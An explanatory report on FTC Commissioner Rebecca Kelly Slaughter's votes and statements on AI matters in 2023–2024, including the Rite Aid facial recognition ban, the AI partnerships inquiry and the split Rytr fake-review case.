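# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's votes and statements on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, 2023–2024

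## Slaughter's role at the FTC and what a commissioner's vote shows

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter was a Democratic member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC dates her time in office from May 2, 2018 to March 18, 2025. Before joining the commission, she was chief counsel to Senator Charles Schumer. She was acting chair of the FTC for some months in 2021. In March 2024 the Senate confirmed her for a second term, due to end in September 2029, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC confirms two members as its board returns to full strength* (2024).

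In 2023 and 2024, Slaughter voted on several matters involving artificial intelligence. The Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, opened an inquiry into partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, and brought a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One of those cases, against a writing tool called Rytr, split the commissioners 3–2. Slaughter was in the majority each time and wrote no opinion of her own in Rite Aid or Rytr. Her votes are therefore most of the evidence of her position on these cases, and how much a vote shows depends on who else was voting and exactly what they were voting on.

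### The five seats

The FTC has five commissioners. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. At most three may belong to the same party, and the president picks the chair (*Civil Government Enforcement*, in the handbook *Antitrust Law Developments*).

No more than three commissioners can belong to one party, but the other two seats can be vacant, as they were for about a year. Noah Phillips, a Republican, resigned in late 2022, and Christine Wilson, the other Republican, left in early 2023. That left the chair, Lina Khan, with Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, all Democrats, according to Legal Dive. Melissa Holyoak, previously solicitor general of Utah, took office on March 25, 2024, according to the FTC's record, and Andrew Ferguson, who had held the same post in Virginia, followed on April 2. (The FTC had announced their confirmation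 on March 8, so some accounts date the change a few weeks too early.) The Commission then had three Democrats and two Republicans through the last of the AI votes, in January 2025.

The Commission voted 3–0 on Rite Aid in December 2023 and 3–0 to open the partnerships inquiry in January 2024, with Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya voting both times. No Republicans were on the Commission then, so neither vote shows bipartisan agreement. The 5–0 votes of September 2024 included two Republicans, Holyoak and Ferguson.

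Slaughter welcomed the change, at least in public. In her prepared testimony to a House subcommittee on July 9, 2024, she called the two Republicans friends and said the FTC's work benefits from "different perspectives and ideas, and even disagreement" (Slaughter, 2024, *Commissioner Slaughter Opening Statement*). She added that the five commissioners had already found both common ground and "some areas of dispute".

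### Deception and unfairness

The consumer cases rest mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate tests, and the FTC can charge a company under either or both.

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers and matters to their choices. If a shop labels a polyester blanket "pure wool", it deceives shoppers, who will probably believe the label and in many cases pay more because of it. Lawyers call the second requirement materiality, which means that the claim would reasonably be expected to affect what a consumer does, according to Justia's *How the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Protects Consumers' Legal Rights*. A label that gave the wrong street for the blanket factory would also be false, but it would not be material, because hardly anyone chooses a blanket by the factory's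 street. The claim only has to be likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find a customer who was misled.

A practice can be unfair even if no one makes a false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC set out these three requirements in a policy statement, where it also said that consumer injury alone can make a practice unfair. Congress added the three-part test to the FTC Act in 1994.

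If an online shop keeps its customers' card numbers on a server with no password and thieves copy them, all three parts of the unfairness test go against the shop, even though it told no lies. The customers lose money, which is a substantial injury. They could not reasonably have avoided the loss, because they had no way of seeing how the shop ran its server. The only benefit was the few minutes somebody saved by not setting a password. By contrast, an unfairness claim fails against a gym that states its monthly fee plainly and lets members cancel with one click. A member who forgets to cancel may lose more money than the card thieves took, but could easily have avoided the loss.

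The last part of the test requires commissioners to weigh harms against benefits, and two people with the same facts can reach different conclusions. The phrase "likely to cause" also lets the FTC act before anyone has suffered harm, so commissioners must decide how much evidence of future harm is enough. Both difficulties came up in the Rytr case.

### How a consent order becomes final

Most companies that face an FTC complaint prefer to settle. A consent order is a settlement that binds a company to stated terms, usually without an admission of wrongdoing or a court ruling on the legal theory. Rytr's consent order went through the usual stages.

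The commissioners first voted on the complaint and the proposed order together. The complaint set out what the FTC believed the company had done and why that broke the law, and the order contained the terms that FTC staff and the company had already agreed to. The FTC announced the 3–2 result on September 25, 2024. The public had 30 days to comment after the FTC published a description of the settlement in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, submitted its comment on November 4, according to the timeline on its page *Rytr*. After receiving comments, the commissioners voted on whether to make the order final. The FTC announced the result, again 3–2, on December 18, along with letters of reply to eight commenters.

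Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge heard its defense or considered whether the FTC was right. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* describes the settlement as a pragmatic way to avoid litigation. The order bound Rytr, but the complaint's legal theory was only that of the three commissioners who voted for it, and neither courts nor later commissioners had to follow it. In December 2025, when Slaughter was no longer a commissioner, the FTC set the order aside by a vote of 2–0.

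In three other cases from the same sweep, all about schemes to sell people "AI-powered" online stores, the FTC sued in federal court, where a judge would decide the outcome. Rite Aid involved the courts more than Rytr did, but less than those three cases. The FTC filed its complaint and the agreed order in a federal court in Pennsylvania, and the order needed approval from that court and from the bankruptcy court, because the chain was in bankruptcy at the time. But a judge who approves terms that both sides have signed does not hold a trial on the facts or the theory, so Rite Aid did not give the FTC a contested ruling on unfairness either.

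The partnerships inquiry was a 6(b) study, in which the FTC compels companies to supply information about a market, and it involved no accusation. Such studies need no specific law enforcement purpose, according to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). Voting to start one commits a commissioner to little more than the view that the questions are worth asking.

### Her own words, joined statements and bare votes

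A commissioner's own statements are the best evidence of what she thinks. Commissioners can attach a statement to any vote, whether or not they agree with the result, and Slaughter did this fairly often. The FTC's list of her statements includes a concurrence in the case against the video game company Cognosphere and a dissent in a matter involving Gateway Pet Memorial Services. Her silence in Rite Aid and Rytr suggests that she felt no strong need to distance herself from either complaint. It is hard to infer more, because a commissioner may stay silent when she agrees with every word of a complaint or when she has mild doubts but no time to write about them.

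Slaughter mentioned AI in her own testimony at a July 2024 hearing on the FTC's budget. She praised the technical skill of the agency's staff, which helped it with "novel challenges such as those posed by artificial intelligence". She then described two possible budgets for 2025. With one percent more money than in 2024, she told the subcommittee, payroll costs would use up the increase, and the FTC would have less capacity to deal with "AI-fueled fraud", scams aimed at veterans, illegal robocalls and threats to children online. With ten percent less, it would have to furlough large numbers of staff, and fraud would "multiply unchecked". The House Appropriations Committee had recently voted for a cut nearly that large, of nine percent, or $37 million. She also asked Congress to restore the FTC's power to recover consumers' money through the federal courts under section 13(b) of the FTC Act,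 which the Supreme Court had taken away three years earlier in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

It is fair to conclude from this that Slaughter saw AI-driven fraud as part of the FTC's job and worth funding. But she mentioned it as one of several items in an argument about money, and she did not say when a company should be held responsible for what its customers do with an AI tool, the question that split the Commission in Rytr eleven weeks later.

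One commissioner writes a joined statement, and others choose whether to formally endorse all or part of it. When the FTC acted against the location data companies Gravy Analytics and Venntel, Bedoya wrote a statement that Khan and Slaughter joined in full and Holyoak joined only in Part I. Because Slaughter could have joined only part of it, it seems right to treat her as endorsing all of Bedoya's reasoning. But the wording and emphasis are still Bedoya's, so the statement should not be quoted as Slaughter's words.

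A vote alone is much less informative, because it shows what a commissioner approved but not why. In the case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", Ferguson voted yes but wrote that his vote "should not be taken as support for" the California bar's separate claim that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. Without that statement, a reader might well have assumed he supported the claim. In January 2025, the FTC even recorded a 5–0 vote to let staff issue the report on the partnerships inquiry, although two of the five commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, attached statements dissenting in part.

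Slaughter's vote on Rytr has the same limitation. The complaint charged that Rytr gave its subscribers the means to deceive the public and that its service was unfair, and a single yes covered both charges and the terms of the order. The tally therefore doesn't show which charge she found more convincing, or whether she would have brought either one alone. But the FTC Act allows the Commission to issue a complaint only if it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, so by voting yes, Slaughter took the position that this standard was met. The vote was 3–2, so the case against Rytr would have failed if she had voted no.

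### The AI votes and the end of her term

The tallies below come from the FTC's press releases, including the one announcing the partnerships inquiry. "None listed" means the agency named no such statement when it announced the vote. Rytr was the only case in the September 2024 sweep that the commissioners did not authorise unanimously, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted at the time in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

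| Matter | Announced | Tally | Who wrote separately | Slaughter wrote or joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rite Aid | December 19, 2023 | 3–0 | Bedoya | None listed |
| Partnerships inquiry, opening | January 25, 2024 | 3–0 | None listed | None listed |
| FBA Machine | June 2024 | 5–0 | None listed | None listed |
| Ascend Ecom | September 25, 2024 | 5–0 | None listed | None listed |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | September 25, 2024 | 5–0 | None listed | None listed |
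| DoNotPay, proposed order | September 25, 2024 | 5–0 | Holyoak, joined by Khan; Ferguson | None listed |
| Rytr, proposed order | September 25, 2024 | 3–2 | Holyoak and Ferguson, dissenting | None listed |
| Rytr, final order | December 18, 2024 | 3–2 | No new statements listed | None listed |
| Partnerships inquiry, staff report | January 17, 2025 | 5–0 | Ferguson and Holyoak, each in partial dissent; Khan's statement still to come | None listed |

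On March 18, 2025, President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal in the FTC Act. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Constitution allows the president to remove FTC commissioners at will. The case concerned the president's control of the executive branch, not her votes on AI.

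## The Rite Aid ban and the inquiry into AI partnerships

Slaughter, Khan and Bedoya approved the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the complaint, Rite Aid used cameras in some of its pharmacies from at least 2012 until 2020 to compare shoppers' faces with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and other people it wanted to keep out (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid disputed this account, and no court ruled on whether it was accurate.

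### The watchlist and its false matches

Each entry on the watchlist, which Rite Aid called an enrollment, included a photograph, a note of what the person had supposedly done and, if known, their name and year of birth. Many photographs were of poor quality. Employees took stills from security cameras, took pictures of people with their phones, or photographed a driver's license or a video screen. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the images indefinitely. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

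When a shopper walked in, the software compared a live image with the list and calculated a confidence score, the estimated likelihood that both pictures showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their work phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most entries on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to call out the person's name first, but by July 2020 more than half of the entries had no name. The alert usually left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

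Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, although they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. In one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single enrolled person, in more than 130 stores across the country. Another enrollment, made in the Bronx in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 percent of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of those alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". A distant alert could be correct, since an enrolled person might travel, but the FTC also counted over 2,000 alerts that came so soon after a faraway alert for the same person that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

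The FTC gave no overall error rate. Rite Aid had not tracked outcomes well enough for anyone to calculate one, and the FTC charged it with that failure, among others.

About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Shoppers in Black, Asian and Latino neighborhoods were therefore more likely to have their faces scanned. The evidence that the software also made more mistakes about some groups is less direct, because the FTC compared neighborhoods and names, not individual shoppers. Alerts with low confidence scores were more often wrong. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the person enrolled in the system had a typically feminine name. In one incident, employees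 called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after the software matched her to a photograph they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

### Applying the unfairness test

The FTC charged that Rite Aid used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches. Injury is the easiest of the unfairness test's three parts to show.

Rite Aid employees followed people around stores, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and sent them away without medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. The complaint mentions wrongful arrest only as a risk, but likely injuries count as well as actual ones.

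Shoppers also had little chance of avoiding the harm. Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras and told employees not to reveal the cameras to customers or the media. A shopper who found out could have gone to another pharmacy, but had no way to avoid resembling a stranger in a blurry photograph.

The FTC addressed benefits in one sentence, which asserted that they did not outweigh the harms. It did not estimate how much theft the system prevented, although preventing theft was the system's purpose. Because the FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take precautions, this gap matters less than it would if the charge had been that facial recognition in shops was unfair in general. The benefit to weigh is mostly what Rite Aid saved by skipping those precautions, which seems unlikely to have been large. The company asked neither vendor for test results before using their software, although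 the first vendor's contract expressly disclaimed accuracy. When Rite Aid's staff argued for expanding the system in an internal presentation, the only risk they listed was "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

This kind of charge would be much harder to bring against a chain that scanned every customer accurately. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that Rite Aid's program would have been wrong even with perfect accuracy, because it treated everyone who entered the store as a suspect. It wanted laws requiring companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces. Slaughter's vote doesn't show whether she agreed with EFF on these points.

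### The order and Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid's five-year ban on facial recognition for security or surveillance applied online as well as in its stores. According to HIPAA Journal, the company had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos it had used in the system, and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received them and tell those parties to delete them too. The deletion requirement also covered any data, models or algorithms derived from the images.

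The order also set conditions for facial recognition after the ban ended and for any other automated biometric security system, meaning one that tracks or flags people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. The FTC said Rite Aid would need solid proof that such a system was accurate before using it, and would have to shut it down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm. The company would also have to post clear notices, investigate complaints, and write to people when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of a match. A second charge, that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 order on data security, led to separate duties to protect personal information.

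Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations (WHYY, *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*). It described the system as a pilot program in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating (The Record, *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*).

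"Limited" is defensible. The FTC referred to hundreds of stores, but it also said the roughly 130 stores in the five-day episode were a majority of those using the technology, so the total at that point was below about 300. Rite Aid had about 2,000 stores when it settled. "Pilot" is much harder to defend, because the system lasted about eight years and, by the FTC's account, the pilot was only a first stage before Rite Aid expanded to more stores. Both sides may be right about the timing. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent, which could well have been before any investigation.

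Bedoya's statement on the case began "Biased face surveillance hurts people", and he told industry to treat the order as "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". The FTC did not list Slaughter or anyone else as joining his statement.

### Slaughter's earlier argument for deleting algorithms

Slaughter had written about much of this two years before the vote in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021), which listed failure to test as one of three common flaws in algorithm design and argued that testing before release was not enough without constant monitoring afterwards. The article is written in Slaughter's first person, so it is good evidence of her own views. In a footnote, she cited "clear and disturbing evidence" that facial recognition was less accurate for people who are not white, and noted that false matches had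 led to the wrongful arrest of at least three Black men. She wanted the FTC to use its unfairness power aggressively against algorithms that harmed people because of their race or other protected status, but admitted that the power was "an imperfect tool" because the agency also had to consider whether people could avoid the harm and what benefits the practice brought.

The article also argued for algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete wrongly obtained or used data along with any models or algorithms built with it. Slaughter's main example was Everalbum, which the FTC said had broken its promises to users about when it would apply facial recognition. In January 2021, the FTC required the company to delete the data it had wrongly obtained and any facial recognition models developed with users' photos or videos. Slaughter reasoned that a company that gave up the data but kept the model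 would still profit from the illegal collection. She wanted companies tempted to train AI on illegally collected data to conclude that it was "Not worth it."

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies deploying facial recognition continue to be watched* treats the Rite Aid order as an example of the same remedy. The order looks very similar, but the reason for deletion is somewhat different. Slaughter's argument concerned data that a company had collected illegally, while the FTC charged Rite Aid with using facial recognition carelessly and did not separately charge that taking the pictures was illegal. Rite Aid had little to gain from a model trained on blurry stills, but if it had kept the watchlist, it could have restarted much the same system when the ban ended. Slaughter's legal basis for the remedy, the FTC's power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation, seems broad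 enough to cover both reasons. Legal scholars were still debating the remedy in August 2026, when Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed Lee's forthcoming article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

Slaughter, along with Khan, also joined Bedoya's May 2023 statement on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, according to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons for the whole tech* (2023). Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely to refine its voice recognition algorithm, and the three commissioners said that wanting data to train a model does not excuse breaking the law.

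### The Tech Summit speech

On January 25, 2024, five weeks after the Rite Aid vote, Slaughter spoke at an FTC summit on AI (transcript in FTC, 2024). She began her argument with the history of social media, which she told as a play in three acts. In the first, people were optimistic, and regulators policed only the most egregious conduct despite early warnings about privacy and consolidation. In the second, the 2010s, users, whistleblowers and experts raised the alarm, and regulators spent most of the decade catching up. By the third, a few very large companies controlled the markets for advertising and attention, journalism was in crisis, and Slaughter was unsure that anyone could still repair the damage. She said that none of this had been inevitable and that inaction "was a policy choice".

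Slaughter thought the AI industry was still developing. Developers need chips, computing power and training data, and large incumbents can control all three. On the panel before her speech, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, had said that three companies dominated cloud computing, one designed most of the advanced chips, one manufactured most of them, and only one made the photolithography equipment needed to produce them.

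Slaughter then turned to the deals between AI developers and large technology companies. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing many large mergers and acquisitions. She said the AI deals were "structured to avoid triggering notification" and could leave a few firms facing either no competitors or competitors that depended on them. She gave no example of a deal structured for this purpose, and a company may have other reasons to prefer a partnership to a merger. But her proposal didn't depend on the motive, because the FTC would have to ask about any deal that companies did not have to report.

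That was why Slaughter was "very pleased to support" the study of AI partnerships that Khan had announced that day. Her vote for it was one of the few on AI that she explained herself. She added that studying a market was no substitute for enforcement where the facts and the law supported it, and that a deal could violate antitrust law even if nobody had to report it in advance.

The speech also covered misleading claims about AI products and the risk of bias. Slaughter worried about systems that were less accurate for some groups, citing facial recognition and its use in marginalized communities. She also worried about algorithms that repeated old economic inequalities while appearing neutral. The FTC had just made similar allegations against Rite Aid. Slaughter did not name the company, though Khan had earlier that day.

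### The partnerships study

The FTC sent compulsory orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The partnerships together involved more than $19 billion of investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024). The companies had 45 days to respond, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024).

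The FTC asked for the agreements and for information about their strategic reasons and practical effects, including effects on products and on governance and oversight rights, according to ExecutiveGov. Khan told the summit that the agency wanted to know whether the deals gave dominant firms undue influence over AI developers or privileged access to them. Microsoft replied that collaboration between American companies had put the United States ahead in AI. Google said the inquiry might shed light on companies that lock in their customers, the South China Morning Post reported.

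On January 17, 2025, the Commission released the staff's report on the AI partnerships. Staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, some rights to revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity from the developers. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Under "areas to watch", staff suggested that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. They did not conclude that the partnerships had harmed competition, and wrote that such an analysis was "beyond the scope" of the report.

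Ferguson, joined by Holyoak, supported publishing the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He thought Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked, and the companies' documents had added useful detail to what was already public. He also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat, a concern close to Slaughter's.

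He dissented from the section on areas to watch. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships between five companies, so he thought it could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about those partnerships. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". This seems too harsh, since staff had hedged their suggestions and the questions follow naturally from the terms of the deals, though he was right that the study did not answer them.

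### Acting too late or too early

Ferguson also warned the FTC not to "charge headlong to regulate AI", because regulation could strangle the technology early or drive it to hostile countries. Slaughter feared that if regulators waited, a few companies could become so entrenched that nobody could undo the result. Both thought the harm they feared would be hard to reverse, which gave each a reason for urgency.

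The experience of social media partly supports Slaughter's argument. Regulators did wait while that market consolidated, but it is only one case, and she did not compare it with markets where early intervention had gone badly. The example also combines problems with different causes. Blocking a merger might have preserved a competitor, but it is much less clear that it would have protected teenagers' mental health.

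AI also differs from social media in a way that matters for Slaughter's argument. Ferguson thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies. If he was right, the developers were possible rivals to the companies funding them, and the terms of the deals would affect whether they could compete. Anthropic had two competing cloud companies as partners, which suggests it depended less on either than it would have on a single backer.

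Ferguson's warning is a weak objection to what Slaughter proposed in the speech. A study imposes no rules on how companies build or sell AI, and the antitrust laws she wanted to enforce already applied to them. Her call for guardrails to ensure AI's "safe deployment and use for all" is closer to what worried him, but she did not say what they should be. Ferguson had also argued in September 2024 that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would entrench the large incumbents further. That is a stronger objection to broad new rules, because large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. It does not apply to asking five companies for their contracts, and Ferguson himself thought the answers were worth publishing.

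Three days after the report came out, President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC, which put him in charge of deciding what to do with it. The agency now had a detailed account of three deals, but a case against any of them would still need evidence that the deal had harmed competition or was likely to.

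## Operation AI Comply and the deception charge against Rytr

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. In four of them, the FTC accused a company of lying about what it sold, and all five commissioners had voted in favor. These were ordinary deception cases, and it made little legal difference that the alleged lies were about AI. The FTC did not accuse the fifth company, Rytr, of misleading its customers, and the commissioners split 3–2 over whether Rytr had broken the law.

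### The unanimous cases

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told consumers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time". According to the FTC, the company employed no lawyers and had not tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional.

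The other three companies sold online stores. Ascend Ecom charged people tens of thousands of dollars for stores that AI would supposedly make profitable, and the FTC alleged it defrauded them of at least $25 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold "AI-powered" stores for as much as $35,000 and advertised incomes of $10,000 a month. The FTC said the company had no evidence for those incomes. FBA Machine, which the FTC had sued in June, guaranteed customers an income from stores that used AI software and allegedly cost them more than $15.9 million.

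Slaughter had argued for this kind of enforcement at the FTC's Tech Summit in January, saying that deceptive AI marketing harms honest competitors as well as customers. A company that admits its legal software makes mistakes will struggle to sell it next to DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". The Commission applied the same reasoning to fake reviews in its case against Rytr, alleging that businesses that don't post them can lose sales to those that do. But DoNotPay wrote its own advertisements, while in Rytr's case the deception would come from any subscriber who posted a fake review.

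### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant for 43 kinds of text, including emails, blogs and story plots. From April 2021, one of these was "Testimonial & Review". Users chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed keywords or a title, and could ask for up to three versions at once. A subscription covering all 43 kinds cost $29 a month for unlimited text, or $9 a month for up to 100,000 characters.

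In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the review title. Rytr produced a review by a "thrilled" dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, although the user had supplied none of those details. When a user asked for a review of a roofing company under the title "called them for roof inspection", Rytr invented a reviewer who was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for over two years.

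Some subscribers generated far more reviews than any honest customer could need. One generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. Even if Rytr's records counted each version of a review separately, that subscriber would have made about 13,000 requests. Another subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Someone who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands for a business of the same name. In all, 24 subscribers generated over 10,000 reviews each, 114 over 1,000, and 630 over 100.

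These heavy users were probably a small minority. The FTC did not say how many subscribers Rytr had, but it put the company's revenue at $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. If all of that came from subscriptions, Rytr must have had at least 10,000 paying customers, since even the unlimited plan cost only $348 a year, so fewer than one in ten of them generated over 100 reviews. The rest may have used Rytr for emails and blogs, or for a handful of reviews, honest or fake.

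The proposed order would ban Rytr from selling or promoting any service "dedicated to" generating consumer reviews or testimonials, or advertised for that purpose. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the order would last 20 years, and its other terms would cover only reporting and compliance, so Rytr would pay nothing. The company had already withdrawn the feature. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* noted that Rytr could keep selling its other tools. The ban would not require it to stop subscribers from using those tools to write reviews.

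### Giving others the means to deceive

The five commissioners voted unanimously for a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, as Truth in Advertising pointed out. But they disagreed about when the law applies to a company that supplies a tool for writing them.

The deception charge relied on means and instrumentalities, the theory that a firm violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive the public. The theory dates to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops it sold to knew the labels were false. The Court still held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

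In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which cancelled the Rytr settlement in December 2025, the Commission described three situations in which it and the courts have accepted the theory:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, such as a false list price, and they pass it on to consumers.
- A supplier sells something inherently deceptive. For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punch boards and push cards, which they custom-made for shops to use in illegal lotteries.
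- A supplier sells something that has honest uses, but knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC*, a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's own. The clockmaker knew about this and did nothing, so the court held it liable.

The FTC's case against Rytr most resembled the one against punch boards. The FTC alleged that the review feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" (*de minimis* means too small to matter). If that was right, the FTC did not need to prove what Rytr knew.

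It is less clear whether Rytr's reviews resembled deceptive marketing material. Rytr's software wrote the false details, and it doesn't help Rytr much that its subscribers knew they were invented, because the shops in *Winsted* also knew the labels were false. But those labels were already on the clothes, while a Rytr user could correct a draft or throw it away.

### The knowledge standard of February 2024

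Seven months before the Rytr vote, Slaughter had endorsed a standard that depended on what the toolmaker knew. On February 15, 2024, she and the Commission's two other Democrats voted 3–0 for a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. They also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and to companies whose products help impersonators. The FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. Such a company would break the rule if it knew or had reason to know that someone was using its product to harm consumers through impersonation.

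Slaughter and Bedoya joined the *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) on the proposal. Khan gave the example of a developer whose tool is designed to make deepfakes (realistic fabricated images and recordings) of IRS officials. The developer would be liable if it "knew or should have known" that scammers would use the tool to deceive people about their taxes. Khan wanted responsibility to fall on the "upstream actors best positioned to halt unlawful use of their tools".

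The Commission had included the knowledge requirement deliberately. Its 2022 proposal had a similar provision without one, which the Commission removed after commenters warned that it would punish suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing.

The Rytr complaint, as written, does not meet this standard because the Commission never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were posting fake reviews. Khan's developer had also built a tool for imitating tax officials, which has few innocent uses, whereas people write honest reviews every day.

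But the FTC could have used the same facts to bring a narrower case, charging Rytr with continuing to serve the replica handbag subscriber and others like it. The figures on heavy users came from Rytr's own records, and anyone there who looked at the replica handbag account would have had good reason to suspect fraud. Under the "should have known" standard, failing to look might have been enough. The FTC would still have needed evidence of what those subscribers did with the reviews, and the natural remedy would have been to cap output or close accounts rather than ban the feature.

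Slaughter's two positions are not strictly inconsistent. The February proposal concerned impersonation, and the Commission could choose to require knowledge in a rule even if Section 5 did not. The Commission had said in the Federal Register (2024) that the proposal "would not change the state of law". That could mean Section 5 already required knowledge, but a rule narrower than the statute would also leave the law unchanged.

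Technology companies and trade groups objected that the proposal on toolmakers might oblige firms to police misuse of their products and discourage them from developing new ones. On December 26, eight days after it announced the final Rytr order, the Commission published its decision "not to proceed" with the proposal for the time being. It gave no reason beyond "further consideration".

### Ferguson's dissent

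Ferguson objected to the deception charge in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which Holyoak joined. He first noted that the Commission did not accuse Rytr of making any false statement, so it had to connect Rytr to somebody else's deception. The lack of a false statement did not by itself decide the case for him, because he accepted the old cases against punch boards, whose makers did not have to lie to anyone.

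Ferguson argued that the Commission had not done so. It did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had published, let alone a false one, and he knew of none. This is a real weakness. The FTC knew that one subscriber had generated hundreds of reviews for specific garage door companies, so its staff could have looked up those companies' reviews online, but nothing in the complaint indicates that they did. It is hard to believe that someone generated 83,000 reviews for moving services and posted none of them, but the Commission left readers to infer that some were posted.

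Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group that urged the Commission to approve the settlement, argued that misleading reviews were the likely use of the service and that the injury was foreseeable. Foreseeability is much easier to prove than knowledge, because almost any company can foresee that some customers will misuse its product. The law firm Kelley Drye similarly read the complaint as suggesting that companies could be liable for failing to anticipate how others might use their services to deceive.

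Ferguson thought the FTC had to show at least that a company knew it was taking part in someone else's deception. He drew partly on copyright law. In *Sony* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that Betamax video recorders did not violate copyright because they had substantial lawful uses, even though people could also use them to copy broadcasts illegally. In *Grokster* (2005), it ruled against file-sharing companies because they had distributed their software intending to promote infringement. These cases are only analogies, since the FTC enforces a different statute and was asking Rytr to give up a feature, not to pay damages. Ferguson also pointed out that the Commission had itself adopted a knowledge standard in February, which was harder for the majority to dismiss.

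Without such a limit, Ferguson wrote, the theory would cover pencils, paper and word processors, and the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Rytr supplied false details and a pencil does not. When a user typed "dog shampoo", Rytr added the claim about a shinier coat. The majority had also alleged that this tool had almost no good use, not that every tool with a possible bad use is illegal.

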